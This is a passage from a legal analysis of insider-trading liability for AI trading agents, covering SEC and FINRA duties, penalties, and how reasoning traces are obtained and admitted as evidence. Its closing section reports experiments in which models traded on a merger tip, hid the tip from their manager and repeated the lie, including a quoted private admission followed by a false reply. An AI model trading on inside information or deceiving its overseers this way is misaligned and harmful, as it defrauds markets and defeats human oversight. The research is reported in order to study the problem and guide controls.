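Such contract terms do not bind the state, which never agreed to them, and they cannot remove a broker's own legal duties. Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act voids any term that binds a person to waive compliance with the Act.

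A contract cannot create a guilty mind either. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees testing the company's own agent, makes them responsible for manipulative trading "regardless of whether you intended it". That wording may decide whether the employee or Robinhood bears a loss, but the SEC would still have to prove scienter in a fraud case. Similarly, telling customers that every investment decision is theirs may help show who made the trade, but it does not make them aware of inside information that only the agent had read.

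House Democrats questioned these arrangements in a letter to Atkins on 23 June 2026. Foster and Sherman (2026) and their co-signatories wrote that brokers' disclaimers "create uncertainty regarding legal responsibility among brokers, AI developers and retail investors". They asked 13 questions, including what liability developers have when their agents trade for retail investors and whether a customer's choice of an outside agent would reduce the broker's obligations, such as its duty to supervise. They also asked whether the SEC needed new powers from Congress.

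The lawmakers wanted answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) had found no public reply by 13 August, and none had come to light by early December. The blog post also points out a gap in Atkins's principle that firms are responsible for the tools they deploy. It is unclear who deployed the tool when a broker provides the account, another company supplies the AI and the customer connects the two. Even a full reply might not settle the retail case, because the letter does not mention insider trading.

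## Duties to prevent misuse, and the penalties for those in control

Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act requires registered brokers and dealers to establish, maintain and enforce written policies "reasonably designed" to prevent the misuse of inside information. Section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act places a similar duty on investment advisers. A firm can violate either provision even if nobody trades, and the SEC does not have to show, as it would in a fraud case, that somebody knew the inside information and meant to deceive.

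Michael and colleagues think these rules may pose "more direct risk" to firms that use AI than an insider trading claim does. In the shared-files case, the SEC would struggle to find a person with scienter, but it could easily show that the trading agent was able to open a deal file. The dispute would then be about whether the firm's controls were reasonable. A firm with a sound system that failed once has a good defence, because perfection isn't required. But reasonableness depends partly on what other firms do, and they have not yet settled on a common practice for AI.

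A firm would have only a weak defence in the wording of section 15(g). The section covers misuse "in violation of" the Exchange Act by the broker or people associated with it, so if no person had scienter, the agent's trade arguably violated nothing and the policies had nothing to prevent. But a firm has to design its policies in advance, when it can't know whether the next person to open an unlocked folder will be honest.

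The wording limits these duties in the retail case. The account owner is neither a broker nor an adviser, so they need no policies. The brokerage needs them, but section 15(g) covers misuse by the broker and its own people, not by a customer's software.

### The Virtu case

Virtu Americas carried out orders for large institutional investors and also traded for its own profit. It told customers that it kept the two businesses apart. In its original complaint, the SEC (2023) alleged that from January 2018 to April 2019 practically anyone at the firm, including those trading for its own profit, could open a database of customers' completed orders with either of two generic usernames and passwords that staff widely shared. A trader could have seen that an institution had been buying a stock all day, guessed that it would continue the next day, and bought first.

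Section 15(g) does not require proof of improper use, and the SEC did not allege that any trader had misused the information. Virtu Financial (2023) made the lack of such an allegation its main defence. It called the access "hypothetical", said it had found the problem itself and told SEC examiners about it, and added that none of the more than 30,000 documents it had supplied showed improper use.

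In August 2024 the judge refused to dismiss the case. Lawyers for both sides agreed at the hearing that no earlier case was on point about section 15(g), according to the National Law Review's *SEC Settles with Broker-Dealer for Policy and Procedure Violations* (2025). A trial might have produced a detailed ruling on what the section requires, but the parties settled. The SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025) announced a consent judgment of 2 December 2025, under which Virtu Americas accepted a $2.5 million penalty and an injunction against violating section 15(g), without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC dropped its other claims, including one that Virtu had negligently misled customers.

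A trading agent that can search all of a bank's documents is in much the same position as Virtu's traders, but the danger may be greater. A human trader has to think of looking in the database and decide to do something wrong, whereas an agent researching a company may routinely search everything it can reach.

It is unclear how keen the SEC is to bring more cases like this. It sued Virtu under its previous chairman, and under Paul Atkins it has often avoided pursuing technical violations that don't involve fraud. But according to the National Law Review article, the settlement suggests that the agency will still pursue some of them.

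### What FINRA and Manabat would require

FINRA Rule 3110 also requires each brokerage firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system that suits its business. FINRA regards its rules as technologically neutral, so they apply to an AI agent as they do to any other tool. In January 2026, FINRA listed "trade execution agents" among the systems firms were beginning to explore. It warned that agents may lack the predictability that traditional supervision relies on.

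FINRA's newest guidance is more restrictive. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) describes the report that FINRA published on 7 December 2026. In that report, FINRA suggests that firms give agents narrow access to systems, log their actions in detail, make clear who can shut them down, and keep them out of trading systems altogether. A firm that followed the last suggestion could let an agent recommend trades, but a person would have to place them.

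These suggestions are not rules, but they could still matter in court because the SEC might cite them as evidence of what a reasonable firm does. A quarter of FINRA's member firms have reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, so an industry standard may form fairly quickly.

Manabat argues that existing compliance policies do not fit AI. They rely partly on deterrence, which does not work on software. They also assume that a firm tests software once and then releases it, whereas an AI system's behaviour can change. A model's parameters normally stay fixed until somebody updates them, but the same model can behave differently when it processes new material, and a supplier may replace it with a newer version. Passing a test is therefore limited evidence of how the system will trade months later.

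Manabat proposes that firms audit their AI systems more often than their other software and require human approval of every action an AI selects. He also suggests separate AI licences for different teams, a ban on unapproved tools, and guidance on how staff write to the model. An Apollo Research experiment gives some support to the last suggestion. Before the trading agent received its tip, it had read a message from its manager demanding better results, failed to find a promising low-risk or medium-risk trade, and seen a forecast of a market downturn. A manager who tells an agent that the desk badly needs a profitable week may weaken the firm's controls.

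Manabat concedes that nobody can count the violations a written policy prevents. The SEC can also use a policy as evidence, as it did with Medivation's against Panuwat. If a bank's policy requires human approval of every order but the bank switches off that step at busy times, the SEC can use the policy against the bank.

### Why an instruction is not enough

A model may ignore an instruction never to use inside information. To follow the instruction, it has to recognise such information. The model may miss it if a deal memo uses code names, or if the model wrongly concludes that the companies have already announced their merger. Sections 15(g) and 204A also require a firm to enforce its policies as well as write them, which is hard to do with only an instruction in a prompt.

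Other controls work outside the model. Michael and colleagues suggest separating restricted data by deal team, company or contract, encrypting it separately, and limiting which models and employees can access it. In the shared-files case, the agent could open any file that nobody had locked. The firm could instead give the agent its own login that opens only folders on an approved list. The agent would then be unable to open a new deal file until someone added its folder to the list, even if nobody had locked the file.

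The information barrier also has to restrict who can use the model. If a deal team gives a model confidential documents, a trader who can question the same model may learn their contents without opening them.

File permissions would not have helped in the tip case, because the employee typed the news directly to the agent. The bank could limit who can send the agent messages. It could also pass every order through a separate program that blocks trades in companies on a restricted list. The program does not process the agent's arguments, so they cannot change its decision. But it works only if someone has put the target on the list, so it would miss trades based on a tip about a company the bank has no dealings with.

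Logs help compliance staff find a trade after it happens and reconstruct how it came about. A useful log would record each message and file the agent received, each order it placed, the times, and the version of the model. Human approval can block a trade before it happens, provided the approver can see what information the order was based on and has time to look. Someone who approves 400 orders a day, seeing only a company name and a price, is unlikely to notice the one based on a deal file.

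None of these controls covers tools the firm doesn't know about. Manabat cites research in which 38% of employees said they shared sensitive work information with AI tools. An employee who pastes a merger document into a personal chatbot moves it outside the firm's permissions and logs.

### Penalties for the trader and for those in control

Section 21A of the Exchange Act lets the SEC ask a court to impose a civil penalty on someone who has committed insider trading. The U.S. Code's *Civil penalties for insider trading* sets the maximum at three times the profit gained or loss avoided. The penalty is in addition to disgorgement, which means giving up the profit itself.

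The SEC can also seek a penalty from a controlling person, meaning someone who directly or indirectly controlled the violator at the time. It must prove one of two things:

- The controlling person knew or recklessly disregarded that the violator was likely to do what they did, and failed to take appropriate steps to prevent it.
- The controlling person knowingly or recklessly failed to establish, maintain or enforce a policy that section 15(g) or section 204A required, and this failure substantially contributed to the violation or permitted it.

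Poor compliance policies are a violation in themselves. Under the second condition, a firm can also face the insider trading penalty if it was reckless in having such policies and they helped an employee trade on inside information.

Section 20(a) covers control more generally. Someone who controls a person liable under the Exchange Act is liable to the same extent, unless the controlling person acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. Amendment notes in the U.S. Code show that Congress expressly extended this liability to SEC actions in 2010. Section 20(a) is easier for the SEC to use than section 21A because the defendant has to prove good faith, although some courts also require the controlling person to have played a culpable part. The SEC cannot use section 20(a) to obtain the triple penalty, because Congress excluded it from actions under section 21A.

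Private investors can use section 20(a) when they sue under section 20A, the provision for people who traded at the same time as the violator. They have five years from the last unlawful trade to sue. The court must subtract from their damages whatever the violator has to disgorge in an SEC case over the same trades.

### Whether software can be the controlled person

Both control provisions are written for cases where one person controls another. Section 21A penalises whoever controlled "the person who committed such violation", and section 20(a) applies to whoever controls a liable person. Congress added section 21A in 1988 under a heading that refers to "illegal insider trading by controlled persons". The Exchange Act defines a person as a human being, a company or a government body, which leaves out software. The SEC's separate power to penalise poor supervision has the same limit, since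 it covers a failure to supervise "another person" who commits a violation.

On this reading, if only the agent did anything wrong, there was no violator, so nobody can be liable for controlling one. A defendant could also argue that courts should not apply a penalty more broadly than its wording allows.

The SEC's best answer is that the bank is the controlled person, since the bank is the buyer and its parent company or senior executives may control it. This reading fits the wording, but it brings back the problem that the control provisions seemed to avoid, because the SEC would still have to prove that the bank committed a violation, including scienter.

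The SEC could also appeal to the purpose of the 1988 Act, in which Congress found that "additional methods" were needed to deter insider trading. If a program does not count as a person under the Act, a bank that replaced 50 traders with agents would run a smaller risk of a control penalty than one that kept them. That is a good reason for Congress to amend the Act, but probably not enough for a court to treat a program as a person.

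The defence therefore has the better argument on the text, but this may matter less in practice. A manager who recklessly disregarded the likelihood that an agent would trade on inside information may have scienter himself, and the SEC could then try to build a fraud case on his state of mind. The gap matters more under the second condition. An executive might recklessly fail to adopt any policy for AI while having no particular reason to expect this agent to misuse inside information. The executive could face the penalty if a human trader then committed the violation, but probably not if the agent made the trade and nobody had scienter.

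### What the tip case could cost

The bank's agent bought 100,000 shares at $40 and sold them at $52. If the SEC proved that the bank had committed insider trading, the bank could have to give up the $1.2 million profit, with interest, and pay a penalty of up to $3.6 million. The most it could owe is $4.8 million before interest.

Even the maximum penalty could be lower, because Section 21A measures profit by the trading price a reasonable period after the news becomes public, not by the price at which the defendant sold. If the shares had settled at $50 by then, the profit for this purpose would be $1 million and the maximum penalty $3 million.

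Suppose instead that the employee is the violator and the bank is liable as a controlling person. The bank's maximum penalty is then the greater of a fixed sum and three times the profit. The SEC's *Adjustments to Civil Monetary Penalty Amounts* (2025) lists the fixed sum as $2,626,135, which still applies because the SEC's *No Adjustment to Civil Monetary Penalty Amounts* (2026) cancelled this year's increase. Three times the profit is more, so the bank's maximum is again $3.6 million, and the employee could face a separate penalty. If the profit had been below about $875,000, the fixed sum would have been higher, and the bank could have owed more than the employee.

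The word "person" causes another difficulty. When the violation consists of passing on information, the U.S. Code counts only the profit of "the person or persons" who received it toward the controlling person's penalty. Because the employee told a program, the bank could argue that no person received the tip, so the relevant profit is zero and the maximum falls to $2,626,135. The SEC would reply that the employee was addressing the bank through its software, and that the bank made $1.2 million. The SEC's argument seems more convincing, since the bank owned the account and kept the money.

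Investors who sold shares while the agent was buying could also sue under section 20A, for at most $1.2 million in total. If the bank had already been required to disgorge the full profit to the SEC, the investors would get nothing.

If the SEC can prove only that the bank's policies were inadequate, section 21A does not apply, because it requires an unlawful trade or tip. The SEC would instead use its general penalty power under section 21(d)(3), the basis for Virtu's penalty according to FX News Group's *SEC obtains final judgment against Virtu Financial and Virtu Americas*. For a firm, the ordinary maximum is $118,225 for each violation. It rises to $591,127 for fraud or for deliberate or reckless disregard of a rule, and to $1,182,251 if that conduct also caused or risked substantial losses to others. A court can exceed these maximums if the firm's gross gain from the violation was greater.

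| What the SEC proves | Profit the bank gives up | Maximum penalty for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| The bank committed insider trading | $1.2 million | $3.6 million |
| An employee committed it, and the bank is liable as a controlling person | $1.2 million | $3.6 million |
| Only that the bank's policies were inadequate | Open to dispute | $118,225 to $1,182,251 for each violation, or the bank's gain from it if greater |

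In a policies case, the parties would probably argue most about whether the $1.2 million resulted from the violation. The SEC could say that with a proper barrier the agent would never have bought the shares. The bank could say that the profit came from a purchase that nobody had proved unlawful. Investment Executive's *Court settlement* reports that Virtu paid no disgorgement, but this is a poor guide to the tip case because the SEC had not alleged that Virtu's traders made money from the customer data. The fixed amounts do not limit the total either, since a court can count more than one violation. Virtu paid $2.5 million, more than twice the highest fixed amount.

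### Directors' duties in Delaware

In Delaware, where more than half of US public companies are incorporated, shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. Lawyers call these suits Caremark claims, after a 1996 case. Manabat thinks the risks of AI are now so well known that boards should have some system for receiving reports about it.

Oversight claims against directors rarely succeed. Courts usually dismiss complaints about business risks as hindsight, and complaints about law-breaking survive only if the facts suggest that management relied on repeated violations to run the company. One insider trade by an agent would not meet that test. Directors would be at greater risk of liability if they had received reports of several trades on clients' confidential information and left the agent's access unchanged.

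## Whether a reasoning trace can be obtained and admitted in court

In the tip case, any text the bank's agent wrote between receiving the employee's message and buying the shares could help show that the message led to the purchase. The SEC or a prosecutor would first have to find someone who still has that text, then persuade a judge to let a jury see it.

### The records an agent leaves

| Record | What it would contain in the tip case | Who normally has it |
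|---|---|---|
| Instructions and messages | The ban on using inside information, and the employee's news about the merger | The bank |
| Tool calls and retrieved documents | Any price checks or news searches before the purchase | The bank |
| Orders | The time, size and price of each purchase | The bank and whoever executed the order |
| Summary of the reasoning | A shortened version of what the model wrote | The bank, if it asked for one |
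| Full reasoning trace | Everything the model wrote before it placed the order | The developer, or the bank if it runs the model itself |

The largest developers do not normally show customers the full trace. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's current technical guide, explains that a different model writes the summary and that no setting returns the original. On recent models even the summary is off by default, so a bank that never changed the setting would have no reasoning in its logs. If the bank's engineers told the model to write out its reasoning in its answers instead, it might refuse. The model can also skip reasoning on a simple request, in which case no trace exists.

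OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy, under which customers can't see the raw reasoning and receive a summary only if they ask for one. A bank that runs a downloadable model on its own computers can obtain the full reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, for example, explains how software can return it for the company's open model. A bank's choice of model therefore partly determines what evidence will exist if a trade goes wrong.

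Anthropic sends customers the full trace, but encrypted. Each block of reasoning comes with a signature, a long string of characters that Anthropic can decrypt but the customer can't. The customer's software sends the signature back so that the model can continue from where it stopped. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes searching the logs on a personal computer for the model's reasoning and finding a 600-character signature with no text. McCanna adds that customers need an enterprise agreement to get the full version, so a large bank might negotiate access that a retail investor could not.

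It is less clear how long the developer keeps its own copy, and OpenAI's guide gives no retention period. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* describes reasoning as "discarded after each turn", but that refers to what the model can use later in the conversation, not what OpenAI deletes from its servers. Some customers choose zero data retention, which requires their software to carry the encrypted reasoning from one request to the next. A bank with that arrangement could hold the only surviving copy of a trace but be unable to read it because it is encrypted.

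### What firms have to keep

SEC Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep order records and business communications, including internal ones, for at least three years. Rule 204-2 requires registered investment advisers to keep order records and written communications about their advice and trades for five years. If the bank trades through a registered broker, the employee's message to the agent and any summary the agent sends to a manager probably count as internal communications.

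The full trace is harder to classify. The model generates it while producing its output and sends it to nobody, so it resembles a trader's private thoughts more than a memo. Neither rule mentions AI, and neither is likely to require a bank to obtain a trace that the developer never gave it. FINRA has suggested that firms store logs of prompts and outputs and, more recently, log their agents' actions in detail. A firm could do both without keeping any of the model's reasoning.

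Separately, anyone who can reasonably expect a lawsuit or investigation must preserve relevant evidence. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) advises companies to keep records of an agent's permissions, testing, monitoring and approval steps, and of its configuration when it acted. A bank should also save the signatures, because software that stores only readable text would discard the encrypted trace. If a party to a federal civil case carelessly loses irreplaceable electronic evidence, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. If the party destroyed the evidence to keep it from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume that it was unfavourable to that party.

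### Asking the bank or the developer

SEC examiners can inspect a registered broker's records without a subpoena. A subpoena to the bank would also cover the agent's instructions, any summaries and the encrypted signatures. A company generally has to produce documents it controls as well as those it physically has, and many courts count a legal right to get a document from someone else as control. If the bank's contract entitles it to the full trace, a subpoena to the bank may be enough to obtain it.

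Otherwise, the investigator has to go to the developer, which may have the full trace or be able to decrypt the bank's copy. The developer is not a suspect, so it has less reason to hide anything, but it has commercial reasons to resist. Anthropic says it provides summaries partly to prevent misuse, and a developer might ask the judge to keep a full trace out of the public record.

The Stored Communications Act could also make a trace harder to obtain. It restricts what companies that offer communication or storage services to the public may disclose about their customers' messages. Whether it covers an AI developer's logs is unsettled. If it does, private investors could not use a subpoena to get the contents from the developer. In many cases the SEC couldn't either, because it cannot apply for a search warrant. Both would have to go through the bank, for example by asking a court to order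 the bank to consent to disclosure. Prosecutors would have less difficulty because they can apply for a warrant.

In the retail case, the developer may be the only useful source. An individual who trades through a phone app probably has an account statement and a chat history, but may have deleted the chat.

### What the trace would tend to prove

Evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less likely. If the agent wrote that the merger would push up the share price and that it should buy before the announcement, that passage tends to show that the message led to the purchase. The government must prove that link in courts that require use of the information. A judge would usually let the jury decide whether the passage accurately reports the cause of the purchase.

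The same passage is much weaker evidence of what anyone at the bank knew. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules, notes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that a statement offered to prove someone's state of mind is relevant only if that person heard it. By the same logic, the SEC could use the trace against a compliance officer only if it had evidence, such as an access log, that the officer read it before the agent finished buying. If the officer saw only a summary that left out the merger, the full trace would not be evidence of what the officer knew.

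A judge can also exclude relevant evidence if its risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. The bank could argue that jurors would treat a line such as "I know this is confidential" as the bank's confession, even though a program wrote it and no employee saw it. The judge might instead admit the trace and instruct the jury to consider it only as evidence of why the agent bought the shares.

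### Showing that the trace is genuine

The party offering a document must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. This is a low standard. One of the bank's engineers could testify about how the logging system works, or a qualified person could certify in writing that it produces accurate records. For a trace from the developer's servers, the SEC would probably need a similar certificate from the developer.

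McCanna calls the displayed reasoning "not authentic" because it is a summary, but in court a real summary is authentic as long as nobody presents it as the original. A bigger obstacle is the rule that a party proving a document's contents must normally produce the original or an exact copy, unless the original is lost or no court process can obtain it. The SEC would probably have to try to get the full trace from the developer before using a summary to prove what the trace contained.

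Some recent Claude models also write short progress updates for the person watching the agent. When summaries are on, Anthropic's system returns these updates in the same form as the summarized reasoning, so a witness might be unable to tell which of the two a passage came from.

The bank controls its own logs, and an employee could delete the message about the merger before handing them over. Anthropic uses the signatures to verify that Claude generated the reasoning, and its newest models also check whether anyone has changed the instructions, the tools or an earlier message in the conversation. If Anthropic ran the bank's stored conversation through that check, a failure could reveal the deletion. But Anthropic designed the check to keep conversations consistent, not to detect fraud, and a conversation might also fail because the bank's software had trimmed old messages to save space.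 An expert would have to explain the result to the jury.

A suspect could also ask a chatbot to write a fake trace that gives an innocent reason for the trade. Furman's committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) for fabricated AI evidence. A party alleging forgery would first need enough evidence to support a finding that the item was forged, and the other side would then have to prove that it was more likely than not genuine. The wording fits traces a little awkwardly because an AI writes the real ones too, so the dispute would be about whether the agent wrote the text before the trade or someone produced it later. The committee is keeping the draft in reserve because courts have seen few such disputes. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026), only 15 of 931 surveyed judges had faced a claim that evidence was a deepfake.

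### Whether the trace is hearsay

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove that its contents are true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker in front of the jury. The federal rule defines a statement as a person's assertion, and a trading agent is not a person.

The Ninth Circuit applied that wording in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), where the government used a Google Earth image to show that border agents had arrested a man on the US side of the Mexican border. The court held that the marker and GPS coordinates on the image were not hearsay because the program had generated them automatically, but said that a marker placed and labelled by a person would have been hearsay. Furman's committee similarly thinks hearsay law probably does not apply to AI output, because the solution to hearsay is cross-examination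 and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

That argument fits a reasoning trace less well than a marker on a map, because a trace is written in sentences, often in the first person, and can read like a confession. If a human trader had written that she should buy before the announcement, her lawyer could ask whether she meant it or was considering an idea that she later rejected. The bank could ask the model the same question, but the answer would be newly generated text, not a memory of the trade. The committee's best substitutes for such questioning are to let the opposing side call an expert or show that the system has contradicted itself, and to have the judge warn jurors not to assume that a machine is reliable.

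The hearsay dispute may make little difference when the SEC offers the trace against the bank. If a court regards the software as an instrument, the trace is not hearsay because no person has made a statement. If it regards the software as the bank's agent, the trace is probably still admissible, because the hearsay rule does not cover statements that a party's agent makes within the scope of the relationship when the opposing side offers them.

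The bank has more to lose from the dispute if it wants to use the trace in its own defence. Suppose the trace shows that the agent had decided on the purchase an hour before the employee's message arrived. The bank can't use the rule about an opponent's statements to introduce its own statements. If a court treated the trace as a statement, the bank would probably have to use the exception for routine business records, which a judge can refuse to apply if the record seems untrustworthy.

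Traces also contain statements written by people, such as the employee's message, and the SEC needs a separate ground for admitting them. The SEC could offer the message to show what the agent received, not to prove that a merger was coming. In a case against the bank, it could also offer the message as a statement by the bank's employee about a matter within the scope of their job.

A criminal defendant has a constitutional right to confront witnesses. The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) that a forensic expert could not pass on another analyst's testimonial findings to the jury as the basis for the expert's own opinion. Prosecutors who have an engineer write a report on what the trace means should therefore expect to call that engineer as a witness.

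### The proposed rule on AI evidence

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert witnesses to use reliable methods and apply them reliably. The rule does not clearly apply when a party presents an AI's conclusions without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standards to AI output that would count as expert testimony if a human gave it. Under the committee's May 2026 revision, the party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced the output, and would have to notify the other side.

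The draft's explanatory note would have judges consider what records the system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether independent evaluators have access to the system. Under the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find the result unreliable, though tests showing a low error rate could outweigh the lack of an explanation. A trace from a model whose developer hides the full reasoning would do poorly on several of these points.

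It is unclear whether Rule 707 would cover a reasoning trace. A human trader who explains why she bought shares is giving ordinary testimony, not an expert opinion, and if a trace is treated the same way, the rule would not apply. The bank could reply that only an expert can judge whether a model's written reasons match what produced the order. That argument is weak if the SEC offers the trace only as a log, to show when the agent received the news.

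The rule may never take effect. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the first version, with the Justice Department dissenting. The committee's *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) reports that it then held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Many critics thought the original term, "machine-generated" evidence, was too broad. The committee narrowed it to artificial intelligence but decided not to publish the new draft yet. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years away from taking effect.

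The committee also scheduled an October 2026 symposium on whether the two AI rules are necessary, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

AI evidence can still be admitted in court despite the delay. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, told the committee that parties can already introduce it without an expert. For now, a judge in the tip case would have to rely on the general rules about authentication and misleading evidence.

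### Privilege

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. An agent choosing shares to buy is not consulting a lawyer, so the bank would have little basis for withholding the trace as privileged. Privilege is more likely to matter after the trade, when people ask an AI what happened.

The leading ruling came in the case of Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, Heppner used Claude to write reports on his possible defences, and FBI agents later seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, ruled that the government could read them. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to share users' data with the authorities,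 so Heppner could not expect confidentiality. The separate protection for lawyers' case preparations did not apply either, because Heppner had acted without his lawyers' direction. The judge wrote that if they had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent.

Rakoff also quoted a January 2026 ruling in the copyright litigation against OpenAI. The ruling found that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations they voluntarily share with an AI company and that the company keeps in the normal course of business. That reasoning would help an investigator seeking a retail investor's chats from the developer.

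Other courts may disagree with *Heppner*. According to AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner*, a ruling on the same day in *Warner v. Gilbarco* reached the opposite conclusion. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that *Warner* concerned someone who had used ChatGPT while representing themselves in a civil case. They had no lawyer to direct the work, which may partly explain the difference. *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (Curl and Kshirsagar, 2026) calls the *Heppner* ruling flawed and raises the case of a defendant who uses an AI translator to communicate with a lawyer.

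If the bank's head of trading asked a public chatbot the next morning whether the purchase was illegal, the SEC could probably obtain the exchange in a court that followed *Heppner*. That exchange might be better evidence of a person's state of mind than anything the agent wrote. Bloomberg Law's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the reasoning extends to some business services, so exchanges on a private company system might not be protected either. The bank would do better to have its lawyers direct any questioning of the agent. That could protect the new exchanges but not the original trace, because giving a lawyer a record that was never privileged does not make it privileged.

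## How much a reasoning trace proves about use

Suppose the judge in the tip case lets the jury read the agent's reasoning trace, where the agent wrote that it should buy the shares before the merger announcement. For that passage to be strong evidence that the agent used the tip, models' written reasons must usually match what produced their decisions. Researchers have tested this in several ways, including in simulated insider trading.

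### The GPT-4 experiment and its successors

The experiment most often cited in this debate is a simulation with GPT-4 that Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research published in 2023. The agent had tools for looking up stocks, trading and messaging colleagues. The researchers tested whether, under pressure, it would trade on the merger tip, hide the reason from its manager, and repeat the lie when asked directly.

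GPT-4 did all three, though not in every run. According to Manabat, when it traded, it usually wrote in its private reasoning that the trade was unethical and illegal, then weighed the risks and justified going ahead. It was much less likely to trade when its instructions strongly discouraged insider trading than when they were permissive or stressed profit.

In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reused the scenario with seven other models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families, none of them among today's most capable. They ran each model 100 times on every combination of four sets of instructions and five kinds of pressure, for 14,000 runs with a single agent and another 14,000 with a team of agents. Public analysis recommended holding the shares, so the agent had little reason to buy apart from the tip.

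Agents working alone traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs, with rates ranging from 14.7% for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to 59.7% for Gemma 3 27B. After trading, the agents hid or misrepresented the role of the tip in 90.8% of their reports, and 96.5% of the agents that did so kept up the deception when the manager asked. Teams of three agents, which divided the research, strategy and final decision, traded on the tip in 68.2% of runs.

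The table shows how often the agents traded under the most severe pressure, when the firm faced layoffs or closure and the agent might be deleted.

| Instructions | One agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the law and refuse to use inside information | 10% | 91% |
| Manage the portfolio competently | 32% | 97% |
| Put returns first | 46% | 98% |
| Maximise returns, even by deceptive or unethical means | 77% | 96% |

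A bank could therefore find that an instruction works well in tests of a single agent but fails almost completely when the bank deploys a team of agents. Onyame and colleagues also trained the models further on examples of honesty unrelated to trading, and the share of runs in which a single agent traded, lied and repeated the lie fell from 31% to 16%. A second stage, in which each model learned to match the word choices of a separate model already trained for honesty, cut it to 6%. Because training affects the results, an investigator would have to test the model that the bank used.

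The most important result for a court is the contrast between what the agents wrote privately and what they told the manager. In one run, the manager asked Llama 3.1 70B whether it had known about the merger. The model wrote privately, "I indeed made my decision based on insider information from Sally", and decided to deny it. It then told the manager that its algorithms had "identified strong upward potential" in the company. A compliance officer who kept only the reply would have an innocent explanation on file and would miss what is close to a confession in the full trace.

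### Whether the motive came from the prompt

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) objects that the original experiment gave the agent both its role and its motive. GPT-4 was playing an investment manager at a struggling firm, so its lies may show only that it could continue such a story.

Shkolnikov tested the objection on two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. Some versions of the prompt gave the agent a reason to hide the source of its trade, while others also told it to describe the trade as the result of public analysis. Compared with the motive alone, adding that instruction raised the preference for concealment by about 48 percentage points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen.

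But the models did more than follow a script. They preferred concealment more when the manager did not already know about the tip, by 33 points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen, even when hiding it brought no financial gain. This effect depended heavily on the question's wording, falling to 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen when the question was phrased negatively.

The objection matters more for scienter than for use. If the tip caused the purchase, it did so whether the agent's pursuit of profit came from its training or its instructions. At a real bank, employees write those instructions, so evidence that the motive came from the prompt would lead an investigator to those employees.

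Another of Shkolnikov's experiments shows why investigators should be careful about questioning an agent after the trade. Shkolnikov told the models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten. They could not have been remembering different choices, because every run was identical until that question. When Shkolnikov wrote a secret choice into the conversation, the models almost always reported it correctly. Their explanations also matched whichever choice they had already given, so a plausible explanation did not show that the choice had been made for that reason.

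An agent that explains its purchase the next morning may be making up a reason. A trace it wrote before placing the order is better evidence, because the trace could have influenced the order. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted a reason in a model's reasoning, such as a concern about mentioning Einstein, and then asked the model why it had left out the expected name. They sorted the replies by whether the model disclosed the planted reason, invented another or avoided the question.

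### When the trace leaves out the tip

Researchers usually test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model mentioned the hint in its trace.

In a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, cited in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

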